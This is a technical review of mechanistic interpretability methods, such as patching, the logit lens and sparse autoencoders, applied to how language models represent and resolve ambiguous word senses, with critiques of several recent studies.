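Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, and correct for this by adding a term for the curvature of M. Their reliability score divides the size of this term by that of the original estimate, so a high value means the component needs checking. On a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right name, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. For the neuron in the example above, a single correction would not change the estimate, because a flat line has no curvature. Five steps would recover 3.2 of the 4 points lost when both heads are removed.

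The corrections helped much less when models had to recall facts. In the 410M Pythia model, the error on that task was 69% with ordinary attribution patching and 64% with integrated gradients over ten steps. This is strange, because integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either ten steps are far too few here, or the estimates and the exact values don't measure quite the same change. None of these tasks involved word senses, so the size of the errors for ambiguous words is unknown.

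### Reading hidden states as predictions

The logit lens skips the later layers. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model, applies the final normalisation and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U:

prediction at layer l = softmax(norm(h(t, l)) · U)

The method ranks the whole vocabulary after each layer. In a causal model, the top-ranked words are possible next tokens, not synonyms of the current one. After "the bank", they might be "was" or "and" whichever sense is intended. The method is therefore more likely to reveal a sense when the next word depends on that sense, such as after "the bank for a".

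In Geva, Caciularu and colleagues' *LM-Debugger* (2022), an interactive tool for inspecting predictions, this kind of reading shows a 24-layer GPT-2 apparently choosing between two senses of "for". "The book is for" can continue with a purpose ("reading") or a person ("him"). The tool ranks the vocabulary before and after each feed-forward block. It also breaks the block's output into one vector per neuron, multiplied by the neuron's activation, and shows which words each vector promotes. These were the top words after four of the blocks for "This book is for", a slight variant:

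| Layer | Top words |
|---|---|
| 4 | example, the, instance, all |
| 10 | the, sale, a, example |
| 15 | sale, anyone, the, ages |
| 20 | anyone, beginners, adults, readers |

Geva and colleagues describe this as a gradual shift from purpose to person that begins around layer 12. But "for example", "for instance" and "for sale" are common phrases in any context, and "example" and "instance" aren't purposes. The early layers may just reflect which words often follow "for", and the rest of the sentence may have more influence later. The sentence also doesn't settle the sense of "for", so the trace shows only that one continuation becomes more likely than another. Geva and colleagues give a single example and did not test whether the listed neurons caused the shift. Running "This knife is for" would be a simple check. If "person" words still replaced the "purpose" words in the same layers,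 the trace would have little to do with the book.

The logit lens is also unreliable in many models, because intermediate layers don't always use the same format as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it worked reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other model families. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo, its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. The smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

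Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the state through a learned linear map for each layer:

prediction at layer l = softmax(norm(A · h(t, l) + b) · U)

Training A and b to match the model's own final predictions, without sense labels, gave much more accurate predictions. But the learned map could perform some of the computation that later layers normally do, just as a probe can do some of the disambiguation itself. A sense that appears at layer 8 may therefore not yet have affected the model's computation there.

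### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units if each one has several functions. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features separate a word's senses more cleanly. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, typically turning each vector of 768 numbers into 24,576 features, and penalised them for using many features at once.

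They then took 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, half with the same meaning and half with different ones. If the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences, the answer was "same meaning". One of their measures was specificity:

specificity = different-meaning pairs with different top features / all different-meaning pairs

The measure rose from around layer 6, and Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers distinguish senses better. At layer 4, it was higher for the attention output than for the feed-forward output or the hidden state, and they credit attention with separating the senses.

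Neither conclusion is secure. An autoencoder that activates features at random almost never picks the same one twice, so its specificity is nearly perfect, as the paper reports. In deeper layers the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations less accurately, and noisier features would also raise specificity. The attention output had a lower F1 score than the other two, which suggests that its top feature often changed even when the meaning didn't. Comparing how often the top feature changes in same-meaning and different-meaning pairs at each layer would show whether the rise in specificity reflects meaning.

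They also used the logit lens to see which words the top features promote. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the list included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, it included "Layout" and "vacated", although "shuttle" appeared there too. The results for "ball" are less convincing. In the sentence about a dance, the top entries included "oons", "istics" and "park", which look like endings for "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". That feature seems to reflect the word's spelling rather than the meaning "formal dance".

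An attribution graph traces a model's output back to its input through intermediate features or neurons. *ADAG* (2026), a system that describes such graphs automatically, builds them from input tokens, neurons and output logits. It computes scores backward from the sum of the highest logits and keeps the neurons whose scores exceed a threshold. Using the sum could exclude the neurons most relevant to an ambiguous word. If the two highest logits were those of "loan" and "swim", a neuron that added 2 to the first and subtracted 2 from the second would score 4 for their difference but 0 for their sum, so the graph would omit it.

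*DifFRACT* (2026) traced the word "bat" in a text-to-image model. Its graphs explain a feature that represents a baseball bat. Features for wings, Batman and darkness dominated the graph when the prompt was about the animal, and features for sport and equipment dominated when it was about baseball. When the prompt was only "a bat", features for both senses were active and the baseball ones had positive scores, but all five images showed the animal.

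Positive scores for baseball features are unsurprising in a graph that explains a baseball feature, and they don't mean that the model had resolved the word to that sense. When the researchers amplified features such as "batter" and "glove", baseball, the weaker sense, appeared in 33% of images at a moderate strength and 70% at a high one. Amplification on this scale shows that these features can change the image, but not that they normally do.

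### Credit that bypasses the ambiguous word

"Cash" makes "loan" more likely even in sentences without "bank". A high score for "cash" may therefore have nothing to do with choosing a sense. One way to check is to replace "bank" with a word that has no relevant ambiguity, as in "She wanted cash, so she went to the village for a". These values of M are invented:

| | "Cash" | "Exercise" | Effect of the cue |
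|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| "Village" | 3 | −2 | 5 |

Integrated gradients with the "exercise" sentence as its baseline would give "cash" the full 6 points in the "bank" sentence. When "village" replaces "bank", 5 of those points remain, so only 1 depends on the ambiguous word. A head that copies "cash" directly to the final position could account for the other 5 without using the state at "bank". The same subtraction works for individual heads and neurons, and those whose scores fall after the replacement are better candidates for disambiguation than those with the highest scores overall.

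## Replacing and removing activations to test what the model uses

Attribution patching only estimates the effect of a change inside the model. Activation patching makes the change and measures its effect exactly.

### Patching one state

A model might continue "She liked the marinated lamb and decided to" with "cook", and the same sentence about a friendly lamb with "pet". A convenient output to measure is

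M = logit("cook") − logit("pet")

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the experiment as three runs on two prompts. In the first run, the researcher uses the "marinated" sentence and saves the hidden state at "lamb" after a chosen layer, such as layer 8. The second run uses the "friendly" sentence unchanged. In the third, the researcher runs the "friendly" sentence again, but replaces the state at "lamb" after the same layer with the saved one before the remaining layers run.

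Suppose M is 4 for "marinated", −2 for "friendly" and 2 for the patched run. The patch has then recovered two thirds of the difference:

R = (M patched − M friendly) / (M marinated − M friendly) = (2 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.67

The researcher repeats this for every layer and position of interest. Both sentences need the same number of tokens, so that "lamb" has the same position in each.

As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a patched activation also carries the results of earlier layers, so a high R at layer 8 doesn't mean that the model resolved the word's sense at that layer.

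*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways of altering the input could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a logit difference like M, but warn that a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. If the patch makes every prediction less certain, the logit of "pet" falls and M rises, even though the logit of "cook" has not risen. Researchers should therefore also check each logit separately.

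### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying the "marinated" state into the "friendly" sentence tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the cooking continuation. Copying the "friendly" state into the "marinated" sentence tests whether the original state was necessary for it. The two tests can give very different answers, as these invented values of M show:

| State at "lamb" | Rest of the sentence from "marinated" | Rest of the sentence from "friendly" |
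|---|---|---|
| From "marinated" | 4 | 2 |
| From "friendly" | 3 | −2 |

Adding the "marinated" state to the "friendly" sentence raises M by 4, but removing it from the "marinated" sentence lowers M by only 1. This could happen if later words attend both to "lamb" and directly to "marinated", and either source is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. In an AND gate, where the model needs both sources, adding one does nothing and removing either breaks the behaviour. *PatchLens* infers from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the model may have a second copy or may need another piece as well.

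The gap between the two results is called the interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define it as

interaction = 4 − 2 − 3 + (−2) = −3

so that the necessity effect (1) is the sufficiency effect (4) plus the interaction. They ranked the attention heads in GPT-2 Small by both effects. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings correlated at 0.996. On a task where the model had to pick the right name, changing all the names lowered the correlation to 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. Their mathematical bound on the interaction shrinks as the two sets of activations get closer, which is a good reason to use minimal pairs.

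Effects measured one component at a time also may not add up to the effect of changing those components together. On the name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small did less damage than replacing only the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the task.

Ablation tests whether a prediction depends on an activation, without requiring a second sentence. The researcher overwrites the activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. This removes everything the activation held, so zeroing the state at "lamb" removes both the sense and the word's identity. If the prediction then fails, it depended on something in that state, though not necessarily the sense. Ablating a few sense-selective neurons, as Ait Hou and Hwa did, is much more specific. Backup components can also mask the effect of an ablation by compensating for what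 was removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution, which would leave a smaller but usually still visible effect.

### Ambiguous words in three causal models

Scott and colleagues used distances, patching and ablation to study ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5 32B (64 layers). They wanted to explain a finding by Capone and colleagues that models' ratings of word similarity hardly correlated with the similarity of the models' hidden states.

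To measure the distances, they used 156 to 167 pairs of sentences with homonyms, depending on the model, and 86 to 94 pairs with words that have acquired a newer, related meaning, such as "mouse". For patching, they copied the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. Patching required the word to be at the same position in both sentences, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 of the others.

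The table gives the results for homonyms, with patching in one direction. The values in each cell are for early, middle and late layers.

| Model | Layer groups | Cosine distance | Overlap with source after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0–3, 4–8, 9–11 | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.79, 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0–6, 7–16, 17–27 | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.73, 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0–14, 15–48, 49–63 | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.23, 0.66, 0.95 |

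Patching in the other direction gave similar results, as did using words with newer meanings. The second comparison provides little evidence about homonyms and polysemes, because the homonym list includes words with related meanings, such as "hand" the body part and "hand" meaning to pass something.

In all three models, the distance between the two uses of a word peaked in the middle layers and then partly fell, but the logit lens predictions from the same states kept diverging. In GPT-2, their average KL divergence rose from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late ones. Scott and colleagues conclude that the models keep the distinction in a form that cosine distance increasingly fails to capture. They also conclude from patching that the late states determine the output. If so, this would explain Capone and colleagues' result, since they measured similarity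 in late layers.

### Doubts about the late layers

A KL divergence of 16.45 is suspiciously large. With natural logarithms, it means the tokens one state favours are typically about 14 million times less probable under the other. It's hard to see how two ordinary uses of "bank" could produce such different predictions for the next word.

A missing normalisation step could explain the rise in divergence. Scott and colleagues describe the logit lens without its usual rescaling of the hidden state. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth because each layer adds to them, and without rescaling, longer states give larger logits and more extreme probabilities. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the logits (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a KL divergence of 0.46. Multiplying both by 10 raises the divergence to about 10 but leaves the cosine distance unchanged. If the researchers did leave out the normalisation,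 much of the rise may have nothing to do with word senses. They also report infinite divergences in Llama's last layers, where the predictions were almost certain, though a model's predictions are rarely that certain after a word like "bank". Comparing the model's own next-token predictions would show how far they diverge without this problem.

The fall in distance may not be about senses either. To check whether word order or grammatical role could explain the distances, Scott and colleagues measured the same word in rearranged sentences in Llama, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These are the medians:

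| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Rearranged sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

The homonyms were further apart than the control word, "cat", at every layer, so word order can't account for the whole distance. But "cat" means the same thing in both sentences, and its distance also rises and then falls. From the middle to the late layers, it drops by 15%, compared with 12% for the homonyms. The late fall in Llama therefore seems to happen whether or not the meaning differs. Subtracting the control distance also moves the largest gap to the early layers.

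The control is also too easy to beat. Rearranged sentences share nearly all their words, while most of the homonym sentences share little besides the homonym. A fairer control would use the same sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for anisotropy, but argue that this doesn't affect their conclusions. They cite research showing that anisotropy in causal models is strongest in the middle layers, and reason that it should therefore make middle-layer distances look smaller, not larger. They add that patching doesn't depend on distances at all. The first argument may hold for Llama and Qwen. In GPT-2, however, Ethayarajh found that even the vectors for random words pointed in almost the same direction in the last layer, which could easily explain a fall from 0.22 to 0.17. The second argument is correct, but patching can't show whether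 the distance between senses really shrinks.

A smaller problem is that the researchers chose the boundaries of the layer groups after seeing their early results, so it isn't surprising that the middle group contains the peak.

### Sentences that match up to the ambiguous word

The sentence pairs for the distance experiment include "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", and "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing". All three models are causal, so the hidden state at "pen" or "cast" is identical in both sentences of a pair at every layer, as is any prediction computed from it. Yet Scott and colleagues report that both pairs passed their filter, which required a KL divergence above 0.5 between the next-token predictions. The filter must therefore have compared predictions at a later position, perhaps the end of the sentence.

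Two pairs hardly affect an average over about 160, but others have a milder version of the same problem. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the state at "bank" reflects only "The" and "bank". The other sentence in the pair is "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", where the clearest cue also comes after "bank". The difference between the two states mostly reflects "The" versus "I need to go to the", rather than the two senses of "bank".

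The patching sentences are better because in some, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", an adjective before "bank" suggests its sense. But a patch transfers everything the state contains about the preceding words. The two uses of "bear" in "The big brown bear catches salmon well" and "She could not bear the heavy weight" differ in part of speech, so swapping their states would change which words can grammatically come next, even if the model did not represent what either "bear" means. Many of the other pairs also combine a noun with a verb, such as "The metal can" and "Yes I can".

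### Where the prediction is read

Scott and colleagues don't state at which position they read the prediction after patching, but their results imply that it was the patched word itself. No attention follows the last layer, so a patch there can't affect any other position. If they had read the prediction at a later word, the effect would have faded to nothing towards the top of the model, but it was strongest there.

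Reading the prediction at the patched word fixes both ends of the curve in advance. At layer 0, the word has the same vector in both sentences, so patching changes nothing and the overlap stays at its original value. The researchers kept only pairs with an overlap below 0.4, so GPT-2's early value of 0.34 may be little more than this original overlap. After the last layer, the model computes the prediction from the patched state alone, so it must match the source exactly. This would also happen with a word whose sense stays the same, such as "cat" in "the black cat" and "our old cat".

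Their other measure, swap effectiveness, has the same problem:

swap effectiveness = D(patched ‖ original) / D(patched ‖ source)

Here D is the KL divergence, "original" is the prediction before patching, and "source" is the prediction in the sentence that supplied the state. For homonyms in GPT-2, the median ratio rose from 0.11–0.14 in early layers to 22–25 in middle layers and 820–1,033 in late layers. When the patched prediction matches the source exactly, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. The very large late values therefore mainly show that the model had few layers left to change the prediction back.

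An overlap of 0.97 in late layers is therefore very weak evidence about word senses. The depth at which the overlap begins to rise is more informative. GPT-2's overlap already averaged 0.79 in layers 4 to 8, so by then the state at the word contained most of what the model needed to predict the next token, and later attention to the other words made only a modest difference. Qwen's overlap was lower in its middle layers, at 0.66, but that group covers 34 layers, and an average over so many can't show where the rise began.

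Reading M at a later word would avoid this problem. In "She liked the marinated lamb and decided to", the model predicts "cook" or "pet" at "to". Patching "lamb" would then have no effect at layer 0 or after the last layer. Any effect in between would have to come from later positions attending to "lamb", which would be much better evidence that the model uses the sense stored there.

### Zeroing a whole layer

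In their third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the hidden state after one layer to zero and measured how much the distances and KL divergences shrank in the layers above. They always left the first two, three or four layers intact.

Zeroing layers affected the three models differently. In GPT-2, zeroing a layer in the first half removed nearly all of the separation between the two uses, but the loss fell steeply from layer 6 and was only about 10% in late layers. Zeroing early layers in Qwen also collapsed both the distances and the divergences between predictions, with the effect on divergences extending to around layer 30. In Llama, the distances shrank by only 4% to 14%, while the divergences shrank by 95% or more wherever the researchers intervened. They couldn't find an architectural explanation, because Qwen behaved more like GPT-2 despite having the same kind of normalisation,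 position encoding and activation function as Llama.

These profiles probably don't show where each model disambiguates words. Zeroing a hidden state after layer 5 removes what all the layers up to that point have added, not just what layer 5 added. If the researchers zeroed every position, the hidden states for the two sentences would also be identical from then on, so all the separation would disappear regardless of what the layer does. That would fit the losses of nearly 100%, but not the small losses in late layers. To test what layer 5 contributes, they could remove only what it adds by setting h(t, 5) equal to h(t, 4).

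Scott and colleagues mention several other limits. They studied only causal models and can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. They didn't train probes, so they can't tell whether the sense stays decodable where the distance shrinks. Search systems usually combine the states of many tokens, often in models trained for that purpose, so the results for single words may not apply to these systems.

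### States the model would not normally produce

A patched model may behave in ways the ordinary model never does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce hidden states outside the model's normal range. Suppose all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. Leaving the normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that ordinary text never uses, and the model may then produce the expected output through that pathway.

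Patching a whole state avoids part of this problem because the state comes from a real run. The patched state and its new context are still an unusual combination, because the state at "lamb" reflects "marinated" but the sentence contains "friendly".

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how serious the problem is by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence. They then used a method that searches for the direction in the hidden state whose replacement best changes the output. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of the method's successes came mainly from the planted pathways, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range.

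Ordinary patching did much better. In the unmodified models, none of the successful whole-state patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in the models with planted pathways, the check detected at most 2.6% of the successes that came from pathways that work through unusual combinations of normal activations. Liu and Chen didn't test word senses.

### Isolating the sense

With RAW-C's sentences, a researcher can replace the state at "bat" in "fruit bat" with the state from "wooden bat" and then, as a control, with the state from "furry bat". Both patches bring in a different adjective, but only the first changes the sense. If both change the prediction by the same amount, the effect probably doesn't come from the change in sense. The comparison should use an output that depends on the sense, such as the logit of a word about flying minus that of a word about hitting.

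It's also possible to replace only the part of the state that reflects the sense. If u is a direction of length 1 that separates the two senses, and h and s are the states in the receiving and source sentences, the patched state is

h′ = h + ((s − h) · u) u

With u = (1, 0, 0), h = (−1, 3, 2) and s = (1, 5, 0), the result is (1, 3, 2). The first number comes from the source s, and the others come from h. The simplest way to find u is to subtract the average state for one sense from the average for the other and scale the difference to length 1. The sentences for the two senses must be well matched, or u will also reflect their topic or grammar. Using averages seems safer than searching for the direction that changes the output most, given what Liu and Chen found. Patching along a random direction would be a useful control.

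Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, judge such interventions by completeness (whether the intended property changed) and selectivity (whether other properties stayed the same). A complete and selective patch at "lamb" would change the prediction from "pet" to "cook" while leaving the model just as likely to treat "lamb" as singular. Their method changes the hidden state in the direction that raises one word's logit relative to another's. This is useful for controlling a model but not for finding where it stores a sense, because such a direction usually exists even when the state contains no information about the sense.

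*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) studies words with temporary definitions. A prompt might define "small" as "big" and then ask for a synonym of "small". The usual meaning of "small" competes with the new one and makes the model less confident in "big". The study includes an especially good control, a neutral prompt that gives the same definition to a word with only weak associations of its own.

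In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang copied states from three positions in the neutral prompt: the defined word, "big" in the definition, and the word in the final question. Together, the three states restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference for "big", measured at the end of the prompt. The best pair restored 59% to 89%. Since "big" is the same token in both prompts, patching its state can't work just by swapping one word for another.

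When Wang replaced only the state at "big" with the corresponding state from a different item, recovery fell in every case tested. These mismatched patches still lowered the competing answer's score, but they lowered the correct answer's score much more than matching patches did. A fall in the competing answer's score was therefore not enough to show that a patch had carried over the right meaning. The same control would work for natural ambiguity. For example, instead of patching in the state at "bat" from "The wooden bat", a researcher could patch in the state at "table" from a sentence about a wooden table.

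## When the clue comes after the ambiguous word

Patching the state at "lamb" can only reveal a sense that the state already encodes. In "The bank was muddy, so we", a causal model's state at "bank" can't depend on "muddy", so the model can only use that clue to settle the sense at "muddy" or later.

The obvious candidate is the state at "muddy" itself. Heads at that position can read "bank", and the later layers could combine the two words into something like "wet ground by a river". The comma, "so" and "we" can also read both words, either separately or through a combined state at "muddy". Or the model may leave the matter open until the last position, where it has to predict a word such as "slipped". (When a model writes text, every position is briefly the last one.)

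It's also possible that no hidden state ever represents the word's sense. "Bank" might make both "slipped" and "queued" more likely, while "muddy" makes only "slipped" more likely. Adding the two effects would give a sensible prediction even if the model never resolved the sense of "bank".

### Literal and metaphorical endings

In *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how Google's Gemma models handle clues that come after the ambiguous word. They took 4,090 words with a literal and a metaphorical sense from WordNet and ChainNet. For each word, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two sentences that are identical up to and including the ambiguous word, then end differently. Human annotators reviewed the pairs.

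Some of the published examples are poor. One pair begins "After the loud and sudden bang" and continues with either fireworks or a new business becoming an overnight success, but a loud and sudden bang is a noise in both cases. Another example continues "The anchor was heavy" with "yet her unwavering hope served as one for the entire family". Here "one" is metaphorical, but "anchor" still means a physical anchor. If many pairs are like this, the endings often change the topic without changing the sense of the word.

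Zeng and colleagues propose that the hidden state at a word such as "key" holds both senses at once, and that attention at later words such as "door" or "possibilities" then extracts the sense that fits. They call this deferred semantic drift.

To compare the two kinds of sentence, they used the Wasserstein distance between sets of vectors. For two sets of equal size, it is the smallest average distance that any one-to-one pairing of their members can achieve:

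W(A, B) = minimum over pairings π of the average of ‖a(i) − b(π(i))‖

At the ambiguous word, the distance between literal and metaphorical states was close to zero in every layer. The causal mask guarantees this, so the result is only a check on the software.

They then lifted the mask for the ambiguous word, letting it attend to the whole sentence. The literal and metaphorical states now diverged, most strongly in roughly layers 11 to 22. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model can distinguish the senses and that only the mask prevents it from doing so at the word itself.

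They planned a third comparison, between the states of the later words in the two kinds of sentence, but report no result for it. A result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the states at "door" and "possibilities" would differ even if "key" were missing from both sentences.

### What later words can retrieve

The main evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from the vectors that later words retrieve from the ambiguous word. For one head, with the ambiguous word at position s and a later word at position t, the retrieved vector is

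c(t) = α(t, s) · v(s)

Zeng and colleagues averaged these vectors over all heads in a layer and all tokens in the ending. The averages for literal and metaphorical sentences were farthest apart in layers 10 to 22. They take this to mean that later words retrieve different information from "key" depending on the context.

Within a single head, that is impossible except in a very limited sense. The head computes v(s) from the state at "key", which is the same in both sentences. So

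c_literal = α_literal · v(s) and c_metaphorical = α_metaphorical · v(s)

c_literal − c_metaphorical = (α_literal − α_metaphorical) · v(s)

The two vectors point in the same direction and can differ only in length, because the ending can change only how strongly the head attends to the ambiguous word.

Averaging over H heads does allow the direction to change, but only because the heads' weights change:

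difference between averages = (1/H) Σ (a_literal(h) − a_metaphorical(h)) · v(s, h), over all heads h

Here a(h) is the average attention that the ending's tokens give to the ambiguous word in head h. Suppose two heads have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If their weights are 0.3 and 0.1 in the literal sentence, the average of the weighted vectors is (0.15, 0.05). If the weights are swapped in the metaphorical sentence, the average is (0.05, 0.15). The average points in a different direction, although each head's weighted vector has changed only in length.

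This could still be a way to select a sense. If one head carried the physical features of a key and another the abstract ones, moving attention from the first to the second would select the metaphor. But the distance doesn't show that this happens, because attention weights differ between any two endings. An ending may give less attention to "key" on average because it is longer or because its words have a different grammatical relation to "key". Comparing two different literal endings for the same beginning would provide a baseline, but Zeng and colleagues don't report one.

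The distance may also peak in the middle layers simply because later tokens pay more attention to the ambiguous word there. If the heads in one layer give "key" weights of 0.02 and 0.03 in the two sentences, and those in another give it 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is ten times as large in the second layer even though the proportions are the same (assuming value vectors of equal length). Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, found that later tokens in Gemma 2 9B pay most attention to an ambiguous word in the middle layers, so the distance would probably peak there even if the word's sense had no effect on which heads attend to it.

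Averaging value vectors from different heads is also a problem. Each head has its own coordinates until the output matrix maps its result back to the hidden state, so the first number in one head's vector doesn't correspond to the first number in another's. Zeng and colleagues' definition leaves out the output matrix.

They also inserted each retrieved vector into a prompt in place of a word and asked the model to explain it. One head's vector produced a remark about the meaning of life. For a head in layer 12, the explanation was a question about whether the key was literal or metaphorical, and they call this head a "disambiguation router". But its vector has the same direction whichever way the sentence ends, so the explanation can't reveal a choice between the endings.

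### Lifting the mask

Removing a model's causal mask makes it run under conditions it was not trained for. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) points out one such condition. Many models encode the relative positions of two tokens during attention, and in training a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, these models have to handle relative positions that never occurred in training.

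*LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on sentence vectors by averaging scores on 56 datasets for tasks such as search and clustering. It also tested a method that gives the model each text twice and uses the hidden states from the second copy.

| Model | Ordinary mask | Mask lifted, no training | Text repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 46.9 | 50.3 |
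| Llama 3 8B | 44.0 | 30.6 | 45.3 |

Lifting the mask badly damaged Llama 3 but helped Mistral. On word-level tasks such as identifying parts of speech, it harmed two other Llama models much more than Mistral. *Causal2Vec* (2025) concludes that many models don't benefit from the change. Neither work establishes how the change would affect Gemma. Zeng and colleagues lifted the mask only for the ambiguous word, which is milder than lifting it everywhere, but they would still need to show that Gemma tolerates it.

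The distance between the unmasked states of "key" doesn't measure a difference in sense, because once "key" can attend to the ending, its state can take in the value vectors of "door" or "possibilities" directly. An unambiguous word like "giraffe" would also have different states before two different endings.

The unmasked states can't show that the ordinary state holds both senses, either. Zeng and colleagues gave the model two unmasked states for "anchor", labelled both "anchor", and asked it to explain the difference. With states from layers 6 to 23, it described a physical anchor and a metaphorical one. But each of those states already included information from its own ending. The test didn't use the ordinary state at "anchor", which is computed before any ending arrives.

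### Steering the continuation

The best evidence in the study comes from an intervention. For each word, Zeng and colleagues calculated a direction from the literal to the metaphorical unmasked states, v_shift. They removed the part of the metaphorical state that lay along the literal one, then averaged what remained. They added this direction to the word's ordinary state and let the model continue the sentence:

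h′ = h + λ · v_shift

For the prompt "After much thought, she realized that the key", one continuation with λ = −1 was about tarnished brass and an old lock, while one with λ = +1 said the key was "a fundamental change in perspective". GPT-5 classified the continuations for five values of λ between −2 and 2, and the share it classified as metaphorical rose as λ increased.

So if a researcher adds a sense to the state at "key", it can influence how the model processes later tokens. This result is informative because the state might have had no such influence. But in an ordinary sentence with a late cue, nothing adds the sense there, and the state is the same whichever ending follows. Steering is much like giving the model "the brass key", where the cue comes first.

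The direction may also encode more than word sense. It comes from states that had attended to the endings, so it could contain traces of words like "lock" and "success" and simply make related words more likely. Adding the same direction at a different noun in the sentence would help show whether the effect depends on "key".

### When later text reads the old state

Research on grammar offers a better design for finding out which position's hidden states a model uses when it processes later text. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" in 24 causal models with up to 70 billion parameters. Readers first take "the deer" as the thing hunted, then "ran" makes them reinterpret it as the subject of a new clause. The model has already computed the states at "the deer" by the time it reaches "ran".

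Ding measured whether the abandoned reading affected the next sentence, which began "While the nurse washed":

L = log P("the baby,") − log P(", the baby")

A high L means the model predicts that the baby is the one washed. To isolate the effect of the abandoned reading, Ding compared four versions of the first sentence, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without a comma after the verb. Only "hunted" without a comma leads readers to first take the deer as the object. This version raised L by an average of 0.72 beyond what the verb and the comma could explain, which roughly doubles the odds. The effect was about three quarters as large as when the deer really was the object.

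Ding then used activation patching to find where the effect came from, replacing the states at "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is already a subject. Across nine models, 37% of the effect remained, and almost none remained in the two largest. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. In two of the models, replacing the states at "the deer" only in the upper half of the layers made no difference, so later tokens must have drawn on those states in the lower half.

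The states from "ran" onwards did make the model readier for the correct structure the next time a similar sentence appeared. Both readings therefore stayed available to later tokens, at different positions.

Word senses might work the same way. If the state at "bank" favors the lender sense, the model could keep using that sense at later tokens, even after "muddy" rules it out. The analogy isn't exact, because "the man hunted" strongly suggests an object, whereas "The bank" may leave both senses open.

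The route can also differ between models. In another experiment, Ding used statements followed by corrections, such as a meeting on Thursday that a second sentence moved to Monday. In eight of nine models, the old day still influenced the answer. Ding then blocked attention to the original statement. In six models, the influence remained when only the answer position was blocked, but disappeared when every position after the statement was blocked, so the positions in between had passed the old day on. In the other three, the answer depended at least partly on attending directly to the original statement.

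The same method would work for "The bank was muddy, so we". Blocking attention from "muddy" to "bank" would keep the model from combining the two words at "muddy". If every position after "muddy" were blocked from attending to "bank" instead, those positions would have only the information about "bank" that "muddy" had passed on. The experiment would again need an unambiguous control, such as "The road was muddy, so we".

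### Reading a word too early

A later token can also attend to an ambiguous word before the model has resolved the word's sense, even when the cue comes first. Lepori and colleagues begin with an error by Google's Gemini. A user said that John was going fishing and walked over to the bank, and Gemini correctly answered that there was water there. The user then said that John had no cash and asked if he could use an ATM at this bank, and Gemini answered yes.

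Their explanation is that the question tokens may attend to "bank" before its sense is resolved. The state at "bank" takes in "fishing" gradually over the layers, and in each layer the question tokens can attend only to the state that "bank" reached in the layer below. If that state doesn't represent a riverbank until layer 25, but the question tokens have finished attending to it by layer 20, they don't receive that sense.

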